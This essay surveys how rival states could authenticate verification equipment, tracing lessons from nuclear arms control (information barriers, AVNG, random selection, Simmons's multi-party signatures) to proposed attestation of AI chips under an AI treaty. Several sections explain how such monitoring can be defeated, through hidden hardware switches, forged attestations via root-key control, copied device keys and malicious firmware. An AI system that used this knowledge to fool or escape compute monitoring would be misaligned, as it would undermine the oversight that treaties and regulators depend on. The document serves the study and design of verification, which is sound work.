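# Joint custody of verification keys and the authentication problem between treaty rivals

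## Why a device trusted by one rival is suspect to the other

Under joint custody of verification keys, the parties to an agreement share control of the cryptographic keys that authenticate evidence of compliance, so that no party can use those keys alone. This suits rivals who rely on machines to monitor each other. Nuclear arms control has dealt with such machines for decades, and researchers have recently extended the problem to artificial intelligence, where the things to monitor are the specialised chips that train and run large models. Both fields face an authentication problem because the device that produces the evidence is on one state's territory and the other state has to trust it, yet either state may have had a chance to tamper with it.

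Suppose that a firm in state A designs AI chips, and that 10,000 of them run in a data centre in state B. A and B have signed a treaty that forbids certain kinds of AI training, and the treaty requires the chips to report what software they run. A worries about tampering. B has the chips in its own building day and night, and could alter some of them so that they report permitted work while they do forbidden work. B worries about the design. A's firm drew every circuit, and may have built in a way to spy on B's models or to switch the data centre off in a crisis. In the language of arms control B is the host, the state on whose territory the monitored item stands, and A is the inspector, the state or body that checks the host's compliance. (American nuclear papers often write "monitoring party" for the inspector; AI papers tend to call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.)

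Both worries appear in the research on AI treaties. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects that chip users would resist verification for fear of spies and saboteurs, and that someone would have to inspect the chips to confirm that the verification mechanisms are present and intact. Baker is fairly hopeful that enough preparation would reduce these problems to a level that nuclear treaties have managed before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about the hardware. Mechanisms on the chip offer the most direct view of what it computes, since every other method has to infer this from outside, but the security features of current and next-generation AI chips look unlikely to be robust. Fixing a flaw in them could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

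B's worry has already arisen in real life, without a treaty. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip designer NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it sold to China. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied the allegations in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, a comparison also reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *'Kill switch'* (November 2026), the columnist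 Pranjal Sharma knew of no widely documented case in which a large chip company had admitted to disabling chips in the field over an export-control violation. He thinks the next batch of chips may well have the means. The clean record is some reassurance, but a state in B's position would hear the same denial from an honest firm as from a dishonest one, and a switch built for a crisis would leave no record of use before the crisis.

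### Keys, signatures and attestation

The treaty in the example depends on a handful of cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Computing a file's hash is easy, but finding a file that produces a given hash is practically impossible. An inspector who knows the hash of the agreed software can therefore check whether an installed copy is identical by comparing their hashes.

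Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A digital signature is a number that the owner of a private key computes from the key and a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that not a single character of the message has changed since. The check does not show who held the private key at the time of signing or whether the message is true.

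A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner, such as chip number 4,217. To rely on the certificate, the inspector in turn has to trust the key that signed it.

In a chain of certificates, each key is certified by the one above it, up to a root key that the parties agree to accept without certification. Whoever controls the root key decides which keys below it count as genuine.

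Attestation combines these tools to produce a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. During manufacture, A's firm gives each chip its own private key, called the device key, and a certificate for the corresponding public key. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it loads. A's inspectors send the chip a fresh random number so that B cannot replay an old answer. The chip signs the number and the hashes with its device key and returns the result with its certificates. A's computer follows the certificates up to the root key, checks the signature, and compares the hashes with the list of agreed software. If every check succeeds, A concludes that a genuine chip is running what the treaty allows.

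NVIDIA already runs something like this for export control. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, must use its tool Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to a company figure reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese summary of reporting by The Register, explains that each chip carries a certificate from the factory. The tool collects readings such as power draw, temperature and network delay, has them signed with the credentials in the hardware, and sends them to an NVIDIA server.

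One firm designs the chip, installs the certificate and runs the server that checks the result, and that firm's own government is the auditor. An export-control office may be content with that, but a government in B's position would notice that everything that makes the evidence believable is on A's side. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features of this kind could serve as backdoors into secure systems. NVIDIA denies that they could.

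### Authentication and certification

Arms controllers named the two worries long before anyone thought of AI treaties. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains appropriate confidence that a monitoring system reports the true state of the monitored item. It defines certification as the process by which the host assures itself that the system will not give away classified information and meets any other requirements the host has for running it in its facility. In the example, A authenticates the chips and B certifies them.

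Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a later paper from Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, adds physical safety to the host's side of the list. It reduces both processes to one test, in which each party asks whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing more. The "nothing more" is hard to establish because neither party can rule out an extra function by watching the agreed ones work. A looks for an extra function that fakes compliance, while B looks for one that leaks secrets or stops the machines. Peter Marleau, also of Sandia, presented the distinction at a meeting in Beijing in December 2015 and stressed in his slides that it applies to the whole system as well as to the hardware (Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*). For the data centre, the whole system would include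 the servers, the network and the software that checks the signatures.

How much each side has to check depends on who supplied the device. Brotz assigns equipment to the last party that had sole control of it, so even an ordinary commercial product counts as the host's if the host bought it and had it ready before the inspectors came. By that rule the 10,000 chips are B's equipment, although A's firm designed them, and A should be as wary of them as of a device B had built. But if A's firm keeps a key that can change the chips after delivery, B arguably never had sole control, and B has about as much to check as A does. B's position is worse if the treaty is reciprocal, as Brotz says such bilateral treaties have been, because B's inspectors would then visit A's data centres and find chips that their rival designed, owns and houses.

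Kouzes and colleagues warn that American usage applies "authentication" to equipment, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities, applies it to the validity of data and uses "vulnerability assessment" for assurance about the equipment. The American report uses "vulnerability assessment" mainly for the host's own search for leaks, so the two sides use both terms differently. The difference over "authentication" persists in the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, which describes authentication measures as giving assurance that information is genuine and comes from the particular piece of equipment. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, accepts both senses of authentication and treats them as related sets of measures.

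"Authentication" can mean two things, and it is safer to give them separate names. Equipment authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that a device reports the truth and that nobody has altered it. Data authentication is proof that a message came from a given device and that nobody changed it afterwards. The signature check in the attestation procedure is only data authentication, so an engineer who says that a chip's report "authenticates" is claiming much less than an American arms inspector would understand by the word.

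("Attestation" has moved too. In Kouzes (2001), in *A Dictionary for Transparency*, a glossary for American monitoring of a Russian store of weapons plutonium and uranium at Mayak, it is the last step of certification, when the host's side approves the complete system for use. The word then named a reassurance for the host. On an AI chip it names evidence for the inspector.)

### Custody of the key and honesty of the device

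Who controls the key and whether the device that uses it is honest are separate questions. "Honest" here is shorthand for four conditions that Kouzes and colleagues set out: the device's design is correct, the builders followed it, the finished device works as designed, and it has no hidden features that would let through items at odds with the host's declaration.

Suppose A and B have solved custody completely. Each device key was generated inside its chip and has never left it, and neither state can use the root key without the other. Now B's engineers rewire 300 of the 10,000 chips so that the hashing circuit reads a clean copy of the agreed software while the processing cores run a forbidden training job. All 10,000 chips return valid attestations. A has strong proof that the reports came from the chips, but 300 of the reports are false.

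A trial run would not expose the 300 either, if B had done the work well. Arms controllers call such a feature a hidden switch. The device passes every calibration and test, then changes to a mode in which forbidden items count as allowed. Kouzes's dictionary lists some possible triggers, including an operator's action, radiation or sound from outside, and the characteristics of the item being measured. On a chip, a rare pattern of input data could presumably be the trigger. Tolk (2007) states flatly in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that performance testing will not detect a hidden switch. B has the same problem in reverse, since even perfect custody of the keys would not reveal a circuit that A's designers had included from the start. Makers of nuclear monitoring equipment can at least keep it simple. Kouzes and colleagues suggest that an older processor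 might be preferable to a powerful new one full of unnecessary features, but an AI chip designed that way would be useless for AI.

Even if both states knew that all 10,000 chips worked as specified, which is more than any inspection can establish, A's firm alone would still hold the root key. Someone in A could generate a new key pair on an ordinary computer, use the root key to certify it as belonging to a chip in B's data centre, and sign a false report of a forbidden training run. The report would pass every check. B would deny it, and a third state could not tell from the signature which of the two was lying.

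Custody can fail on B's side as well. If B copies the device key out of an otherwise untouched chip, it can have another computer use the key to answer A's challenges with the right hashes, and use the chip for whatever it likes. Under the IAEA glossary's rule for such cases, once someone has compromised a component critical to a device's security, the agency can no longer authenticate the information from that device or use it to draw conclusions.

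Some proposals tackle both questions with one piece of hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a design for proving a chip's location, in which a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a secure processor beside it. An attempt to interfere with the mechanism or extract its private key would, for example, make the AI chip destroy itself. The paper estimates that development would take one to two years, and that mass production and retrofitting existing chips would take another year. The enclosure would make it hard for B to tamper with the device, but it would not protect B against whoever built the processor before the enclosure was closed. The design calls for a processor that both sides trust, which leaves the original problem of how two rivals would come to trust the same processor.

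### What a key-holder can do

The holder of a key can do three kinds of harm: forge evidence, block evidence, or change the device through an update.

With a stolen device key, B can fake the reports of only one chip, so it would need to steal a great many keys to hide a large training run. Whoever holds the root key can certify any number of nonexistent chips. A could use this ability to fabricate violations, and B, if it held the root key, could fabricate a hall full of compliant chips.

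A rival that holds the root key can block verification by refusing to sign. Suppose 500 of B's chips break down and A, the sole holder of the key, declines to certify the replacements. The new chips work and send reports, but no checking computer accepts them. If the treaty counts an unverified chip as a violation, A has created 500 violations by refusing to sign. If the treaty counts it as a technical fault, B could hide chips by leaving them uncertified if it held the key instead. Under some schemes, the refusal would also stop the chips from running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions chips that need an operating licence from an international regulator, and whoever can withhold the signature on that licence can idle the data centre.

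A chip of this kind accepts new firmware, the low-level software that governs its basic functions, only if it is signed with another key, the firmware-signing key. With that key, A's firm could add a shutdown command or a covert channel to chips that were harmless on delivery. If B had the key, it could install firmware that reports one program's hash as another's, and A would notice only if an earlier, unchangeable stage of the chip had also hashed the firmware. Sharma writes that remote disabling typically works through software, firmware or licensing rather than by physically cutting power to the silicon. If so, much of B's fear of a kill switch is about who holds the firmware-signing key.

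Custody of the firmware-signing key also affects whether a device stays honest, since the key's holder can turn an honest device into a dishonest one. Good custody prevents that, but it doesn't stop A's designers from hiding something in the silicon or B's engineers from soldering something on later. The two states can't do without updates, because flaws turn up and have to be repaired. Kouzes and colleagues hold that the inspector must authenticate a system again after every repair or upgrade, and a single firmware release would upgrade all 10,000 chips.

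## How arms control checks jointly used equipment

Arms controllers worked out most of their methods on a radiation detector, a much simpler machine than an AI chip, which has to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a nuclear weapon. IAEA inspectors routinely measure plutonium in civilian plants. They see the full gamma-ray spectrum and the neutron counts, and they can test their instruments on samples they have measured independently. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes this equipment as robust and its authentication as well understood, but also calls it very intrusive. If inspectors used it on a weapon component, it would reveal classified information such as the plutonium's isotopic composition. The host might even breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty by allowing this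 if the inspector came from a state without nuclear weapons.

Inspections usually address this problem with an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that shows the inspector an agreed result but withholds the sensitive measurement behind it. The two sides agree in advance on a few attributes to check, such as whether the item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A computer behind the barrier compares the measurement with the threshold and lights a green or red lamp. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) attributes much of the difficulty of authentication to this arrangement, because inspectors may not see the data or touch the machine. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) notes that a barrier that protects the host's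 secrets well is equally effective at keeping evidence from the inspector. An inspector who sees only a green lamp cannot tell whether it is responding to the measurement or is just wired to a battery.

The host usually supplies the measuring machine, because it does not want a foreign computer taking in its weapons data. It keeps the machine in its own building and operates it while the inspectors watch. Calibration does little to help the inspectors check the machine, because the best test samples would come from the stock they are there to verify, and they may not measure those samples openly. They have to use unclassified material instead, which may be quite unlike a weapon component.

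Inspectors may not take a machine away once it has measured a secret item, so in practice they can examine it only before its first such measurement. Tolk recommends that inspectors take away randomly chosen devices and, if necessary, destroy them in a laboratory, but he rules this out for any device that has already measured something sensitive. MacArthur and colleagues want machines that hold no secrets when the power is off. This would ease the problem, but the host's weapons data could be exposed if the memory had not really emptied.

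*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) states that if the inspector cannot establish that the machine is credible, it would be much cheaper to take the host's word about the container than about the machine.

### Who builds the machine

The two sides can get the machine in four ways, each of which leaves them different things to check.

| Source of the machine | What the host must check | What the inspector must check |
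|---|---|---|
| Built by the host | Little, since its own engineers know the design | The whole design, every part and all the software, often with very limited access |
| Built by the inspector | Anything that could store or transmit a secret, and whether the machine is safe to use in the building | Whether the host has altered it since delivery |
| Designed jointly | Whether each copy matches the agreed design and leaks nothing | Whether each copy matches the agreed design, and whether the host has altered it since |
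| Bought on the open market | Whether a product made for other customers leaks secrets, and whether the inspector reached it first | Whether it has unwanted functions, and whether the host reached it first |

Most IAEA inspections follow the inspector-built model, according to MacArthur and colleagues. The agency designs, builds and authenticates the equipment, then gives the host a chance to certify it. For American systems that measure weapons plutonium, the host has built the equipment, and the inspector's chance to authenticate it is often very constrained. Under both models, the builder expects to be the last to handle the equipment before use. This is reasonable, since anyone who handles it later could undo the builder's checks, but only one side can be last.

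Buying equipment on the open market can avoid a dispute over who builds it. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which a party buys hardware and software anonymously so that an adversary does not know which units to alter. He would include the compilers, the programs that turn human-readable source code into the code a machine runs, and would buy enough microprocessors and memory chips for the whole inspection regime, preferably from a single production lot. Blind buys do not protect against a manufacturer that puts the same feature into everything it sells, which is what a state in B's position suspects of an AI chip from A.

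When both sides design the equipment together, neither has to examine an unfamiliar machine. In a report on its work with Britain, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2017) explains that engineers from both parties know a joint design intimately and can build in what certification and authentication each require, instead of adding one of them afterwards. The two sets of requirements overlap, and ten of the fourteen design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list serve both, including simplicity, modularity and complete documentation. Each side may refuse a "black box", any element from the other side that it does not fully understand, and either can veto the whole design.

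In the slides for their talk, MacArthur and colleagues add "no secret keys" to the rule against black boxes, for both host and inspector. An attesting chip cannot comply, because its device key is useless as evidence once anyone knows it. Two rivals who jointly designed such a chip would therefore have to make an exception for the key and agree on how the chip gets it.

### What the programmes built

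Brookhaven National Laboratory's CIVET, an early American system with an information barrier, used secret keys that its designers meant the two sides to hold jointly. CIVET compared items with a template, the pattern of gamma-ray lines from a weapon known to be genuine, such as one taken from a deployed missile. As NNSA describes the concept, dual-key encryption would prevent either party from reading or changing the template, and dual keys would also be used to check the software while it ran. The rest of the system was deliberately simple, with open code running on a basic microprocessor.

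Sandia followed with TRADS, a system for measuring attributes, in 1999 and TRIS, a system for matching templates, in 2001. Both have a "trusted processor" inside a steel enclosure designed to reveal tampering. The first version of TRIS used a commercial analyser outside the enclosure to sort the radiation pulses by energy, but the 2010 version has a trusted analyser inside.

The Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002, came closest to using such a machine between real rivals. From December 1997, specialists from all three worked on ways to verify plutonium from weapons programmes without revealing classified information. They settled on three attributes to check: plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and the mass exceeds a threshold, which they had still not set in 2001.

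The AVNG design combined a neutron counter with a gamma-ray detector. Langner and colleagues describe how its specification addressed both sides' fears. The software was stored in memory chips that nobody could rewrite, there was no hard disk, and the operator had only a few simple switches. Secret data stayed in memory that lost its contents when the power went off, and a "security watchdog" cut the power if anyone intruded during a secret measurement.

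AVNG also had two modes. In open mode, the inspector could see all the raw data from unclassified samples. In secure mode, the system gave only a yes or no. The designers kept the security switches separate from the measuring electronics, which received no sign of which mode was on. A hidden switch therefore could not use the change of mode as its trigger, so correct operation in open mode was better evidence that the system also worked correctly in secure mode.

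American engineers demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and a second, outside the initiative proper, in the summer of 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode gave no diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. To a suspicious inspector, such faults would look much like the effects of a hidden switch. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display of error codes for the host, behind a one-way barrier to assure the inspector that the host was not using it to tamper.

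The new American and Russian governments declared the Trilateral Initiative a success and ended it by the autumn of 2002, and the negotiations that should have put it into practice never took place. Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the initiative, counted the authentication of instruments among its unresolved issues, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna. Scientists continued to work on AVNG and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. MacArthur and colleagues regard the project as only a partial demonstration of joint development.

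Britain and Norway began designing equipment together in 2007, in the first such collaboration between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their 2015 report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a light, battery-powered information barrier that is made of standard electronic components and checks only the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The team measured plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in autumn 2012, with Euratom inspectors present, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor executes, to learn whether one would be easier to authenticate. The method is public, and Syed, Husviet and colleagues have since applied it to spent reactor fuel (*Testing And Verifying Information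 Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*).

The two governments called the device a research tool that would be challenging to deploy. An exercise at a British weapons site in December 2010 had already shown some of the reasons. The Norwegians playing the inspectors received no building plans and no details of how the weapon containers were made. They could not rule out that the host might distort the detector's readings from outside, so even a detector that nobody had tampered with would not have helped them much. They left without a suitable inspection strategy.

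American and British laboratories have cooperated since 2000 under an agreement that allows them to exchange classified weapons data, so they could test equipment on real warheads without fearing a leak. At a 2009 workshop on authentication technologies, their specialists found several less useful than predicted. By a second workshop in 2014, they favoured joint development and were already designing a portal monitor together. The monitor is a gate that detects small quantities of fissile material, and they wanted it partly to find out whether a host can certify a machine while an inspector authenticates it. The two allies work well together, but neither has much reason to suspect the other of planting a hidden switch in shared equipment.

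### Random selection

MacArthur and colleagues offer a way around the quarrel over who handles the machine last. It has six steps.

1. Host and inspector develop the machine together, and each receives a reference copy of the agreed design.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. The two sides store the rest under joint seal as spares.
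4. The inspector's engineers examine the copies they took home in any way they like.
5. In the host's facility, both sides run functional tests on the copy chosen for use.
6. They use that copy to measure the weapon component.

The host has the last private access to every copy, so it knows that no inspector has slipped a transmitter into the one that will measure its weapons. But it must finish this private work before learning which copy the inspector will use. If the copies are identical, the inspector's engineers can apply what they learn from the ones at home to the one they may not take apart. Kouzes and Fuller think random selection may be the most powerful authentication tool, and they would use it on components as well as whole machines. When a memory chip fails, for example, the inspector could pick its replacement from the spares and take another spare home.

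All this depends on custody of the copies. The host has to guard them between certification and inspection. The inspector has to make sure that nobody swaps or alters the chosen copy before use, and that the copies sent home arrive unchanged. The copy in use is harder for the inspector to secure because it stays in the host's building. Seals and tamper-indicating enclosures help, and Kouzes and Fuller would add a video camera so that a cheat would have to defeat the seal and the camera at once.

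Functional tests are also awkward. A realistic test would use several kilograms of weapons material, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could place a trusted sample in the machine without the host knowing which sample it was. A pulse generator could imitate a detector's signals and test everything downstream, but not the detectors. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are poorly understood.

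### The odds for a cheat

Suppose there are ten copies, and the host has tampered with *k* of them. The inspector uses one, takes four home to examine, and leaves five under seal. Assume the examination detects any tampering in those four.

Cheating succeeds only if the copy in use is subverted and all four copies at home are clean. The chance that the inspector picks a subverted copy for use is *k*/10. Nine copies then remain, of which 10 − *k* are clean. There are 126 ways to choose four copies from nine, and C(10 − *k*, 4) ways to choose four clean ones, where C(*n*, 4) stands for the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. So the probability of success is

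(*k*/10) × C(10 − *k*, 4) / 126.

This gives 0.1 × 126/126 = 0.10 for one subverted copy, 0.2 × 70/126 ≈ 0.11 for two, and 0.5 × 5/126 ≈ 0.02 for five. The chance of being caught comes from a similar count over the 210 ways to choose four copies from ten.

| Subverted copies | Cheating succeeds | Inspector finds tampering | Subverted copies all stay in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
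| 2 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The host's chance of success is highest with two subverted copies, but even then the host is six times as likely to be caught as to succeed. With one subverted copy, the examination at home does not lower the host's chance of success, because if the inspector picks the bad copy for use, every copy taken home is clean. The chance would still be 0.10 if the inspector took all nine of the others home. Only more copies would lower it, to 0.02 with fifty. Repeated inspections also favour the inspector, since a host that has to cheat at three of them, with a fresh set of ten copies each time, has at most a 1 in 729 chance of succeeding at all three.

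These figures are valid only if the host cannot predict or influence the choice, so the host cannot supply the random numbers. They also require that nobody swaps a copy afterwards and that any tampering is limited to individual copies. If one side hid a feature in the joint design, every copy has it, and it makes no difference which one is chosen.

The assumption that examination always finds tampering is the most doubtful. If the engineers recognise only one subverted copy in five, independently each time, the host can subvert all ten copies and the probability that all four examinations miss is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Even this estimate is too favourable to the inspector, because engineers who miss a switch in one copy will probably miss the same switch in the other three. If they cannot find it at all, the host succeeds every time, however many copies they take home. The same holds for any scheme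 that samples AI chips for scanning.

### Processors and programmable logic

Whether an examination can find tampering depends mostly on what is inside the machine. Engineers can compare a simple circuit with its drawing by eye or by X-ray. Brotz points out that the complexity of new verification equipment is increasingly in software and programmable logic, where such inspection is not enough because two chips that look identical can hold different programs.

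Geelhood and colleagues wrote their guidelines with Russian-built equipment for the Mayak store in mind. They show that many things could trigger a hidden switch, including how long an operator presses a button, the interval between two presses, the value on a container's bar code, or the container's weight. An unused port could let a signal in, and unused memory could hold a program that nobody examined, so they want such ports grounded and such memory removed or erased. They consider operating systems generally impossible to authenticate, because corruption in something the size of Microsoft Windows would be essentially undetectable. They prefer to have no operating system and to write the measurement program so that it starts the machine by itself.

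*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), written for Sandia and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), describes a trade-off in the choice of processor. A general-purpose processor is cheap but has many functions that the treaty does not need. An application-specific chip can be limited to the agreed functions, but costs much more. The field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture, falls between the two. Geelhood and colleagues think that inspectors can readily verify a properly designed FPGA, but that the contents of an application-specific chip may be harder to confirm, even though it can have fewer functions.

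The Sandia-AWE framework divides the inspector's task into four objectives. First, the designs of the hardware and its application must have the functions in the agreed requirements and no others. Second, no intermediate development step may have introduced an unwanted function. Third, the machine as built must be equivalent to the verified design. Fourth, nothing may alter the machine's functions while it operates. Researchers can use the framework to see which methods cover which objective and to compare types of processor by how easy they are to authenticate, but the framework does not itself authenticate anything.

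In his later paper, Brotz describes how inspection during development would work. For a circuit board, engineers draw a schematic, convert it into a netlist (a list of all the connections), and then lay the connections out on a physical board. The inspector compares the schematic with the agreed requirements. If the schematic has every required function and no extra ones, it becomes the trusted reference for checking the netlist, which in turn becomes the reference for the layout. An inspector who sees only the finished board has to make one large comparison with the requirements, which is harder and leaves more uncertainty.

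If a trusted copy of a program exists, a computer can check the installed program against it exactly, by comparing the two bit by bit or comparing their hashes. Kouzes and Fuller insist that the inspector first rebuild the program from its source code with the original compiler and confirm that the result is identical to what the machine runs, because otherwise the machine may be running a different program from the one the inspector studied.

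Other comparisons are functional, as when an engineer judges whether a netlist does what the schematic describes. Brotz admits that a positive result in a functional comparison is likely to leave some doubt, and that many of the necessary tools do not yet exist. He proposes testing a tool by giving it some honest designs and some with a function secretly added or removed, then recording how often it judges each kind correctly. One organisation could make the changes while another, working blind, looks for them.

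Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, agree that programmable devices make authentication harder. They propose dividing the machine into modules, so that one party can supply a module that matters to it and the other can still trust it. They believe this may be a major breakthrough.

A more radical option is to avoid using a computer. In his Beijing slides, Marleau asked how anyone could trust digital code and discussed a method that records neutrons in bubble detectors, which need no electronics. The host preloads the detectors with the inverse of the image that a genuine weapon would produce, so that a matching item yields a featureless image. The host presents several loaded detectors and several items, and the inspector decides which detector goes with which item. A host with one fake item would have to guess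 which detector the inspector would pair with it. Marleau was still unsure how the inspector would know that a relevant measurement had taken place. The method also does not help when the item being monitored is itself a computer.

### What a Common Criteria evaluation adds

An inspector has to decide how much checking is enough. The American definition of authentication uses the phrase "appropriate confidence", which is a poor basis for a negotiation. American specialists therefore borrowed from the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of information technology. The standard has seven levels, each requiring more evidence and closer scrutiny than the one below.

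Kouzes and Fuller describe an adaptation of the Common Criteria with five Authentication Assurance Levels, from 0 to 4. At level 0 the inspector can have no confidence in the equipment, for instance because the developer supplied no documentation and kept the inspector's engineers out of design reviews and tests. Level 1, the minimum for any monitoring equipment, requires evidence that the machine works as documented. Level 2 adds scrutiny of the detailed design and a search for covert channels, hidden paths by which information could leave. Level 3 is the preferred level, and level 4 is the highest they consider economically possible. A product at either of the two lowest Common Criteria levels would count as level 0, so an ordinary security certificate may give an arms inspector no confidence.

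The levels would let two states write a specific standard into a treaty and work out what each additional degree of confidence costs. However, they measure how thoroughly someone examined the machine, not whether it can be trusted. Much of the evidence also has to come from the developer, which is the party under suspicion if the host built the machine.

Work on the idea has been slow. In *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification*, Benz, Tolk and MacDougall (2017) returned to it because they found the standard's aims nearly identical to those of arms control. In *Authentication and Certification Approach*, Warner, Tanner and colleagues (2017) reported on the first trial of a related checklist, sixteen years after Kouzes and Fuller described their levels. The trial used a fairly simple handheld radiation detector and began with tests that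 would not damage it.

### The hidden trigger

A sceptic can still object that none of these measures proves a machine has no hidden switch. Functional tests miss such a switch unless, as Geelhood and colleagues observe, someone compels the host to supply the trigger. An engineer who takes the machine apart and finds nothing may have overlooked it.

Practitioners such as Geelhood and colleagues hold that a machine can be authenticated only if its hardware and software are completely open, so that the inspector can follow the data through every step from the detector to the lamp. The inspector then does not have to hunt for a hidden trigger or guess what a suspicious component might do, because any component or line of code that the documentation does not explain is reason enough to reject the machine. Shielding and the removal of spare inputs give a trigger fewer ways to reach the machine,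 and random selection makes it risky to plant a switch in only some of the copies. Norway and the United Kingdom similarly see a verification regime as a combination of many elements, each of which may be weak.

This works well for a machine that a small team can understand completely, such as a detector with a few thousand lines of code and no operating system. It works less well as the machine grows, because every unexplained component must be explained or removed, and the inspector's engineers must be able to notice a function disguised as something innocent. Modern AI chips have tens of billions of transistors, and their designers treat much of the design as a trade secret. A government in B's position could demand the openness that Geelhood and colleagues require, but A's firm would probably refuse, and even if it agreed, B would need a very large team to examine the design.

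## Signing data from a device on the rival's territory

Even after both sides have checked a detector, its readings must cross the host's territory to reach the inspector. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with a treaty banning all nuclear tests in mind. To detect underground explosions, the inspector would want to bury seismometers in the host's soil and have them send readings home continuously. The host controls the land and the cable, and could replace the trace of an explosion with a recording of a quiet day. The inspector therefore needs to authenticate every reading.

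The host also worries that a foreign instrument sending coded messages out of the country might be reporting military traffic along with earthquakes, so it wants to read everything the instrument sends. Encrypting the readings would prevent that, but sending them in plain text would let the host alter them. Simmons called what the two sides needed "message authentication without secrecy".

He completed his series of solutions in 1988 with *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He assumes there that a sound instrument exists and that the parties can cheat only by forging, changing or replaying its data. He therefore answers who controls the key, and leaves tampering with the sensor to the inspection methods described earlier.

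### From one key-holder to several

The simplest arrangement is a secret key that the inspector puts in the instrument and also keeps at home. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the instrument adds sixteen zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts the whole. An encrypted message made up without the key has one chance in 65,536 of decrypting to something that ends in sixteen zeros. The inspector can therefore be fairly sure that the host has forged nothing, but the host cannot read what leaves its territory.

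The instrument could instead send the reading in plain text with a short code computed from the reading and a secret key. Mukhortova discusses a standard code of this kind, the HMAC, in a conference poster on data from test-ban inspections. The same key both makes and checks the code. The host can see the reading but cannot tell whether the code was computed from it or contains secret intelligence. The inspector can also compute a valid code for a fabricated reading of an explosion that never happened.

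The inspector can let the host check what has been sent by using a new key for every message and handing over the old key once the message has arrived. The host cannot have the key any earlier, because it could then encrypt false readings that would pass as genuine. The host therefore has to trust the inspector for the length of one message, since it can find stolen secrets in the message only after the inspector has received them. Simmons warns that this risk may be unacceptable if the message is very long. Handing over the key also makes the old messages useless as evidence, because both sides can then forge them. An American design from the 1970s for sensors in missile silos dealt with this by having every interested party log each message before anyone released a key.

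Public-key signatures remove the delay. The instrument signs with a private key, and the host has the public key from the start, so the host can check each message before letting it out but cannot forge one. Simmons considered this the vital difference, because neither side has to trust the other even temporarily. But the inspector who made the key pair may have kept a copy of the private key, and could use it to sign a false record of an explosion.

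Simmons's 1988 solution chains together separate authentication channels, one from each party. In the simplest version, the inspector and the host each install a signing unit that holds only its owner's private key, and an outside state can add another. A message counts as genuine only if every signature is valid. Each party has to trust only its own unit, and a forger would need help from every party. None of the data has to be secret. Simmons concluded that nearly two decades of development had produced a complete technical solution.

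That is true of forgery, given his assumption about the instrument, but less true of obstruction, because a party can stop valid messages by disabling its own unit. The host and the inspector could also conspire against an outside state that had no unit in the chain, perhaps because each preferred to overlook the other's tests.

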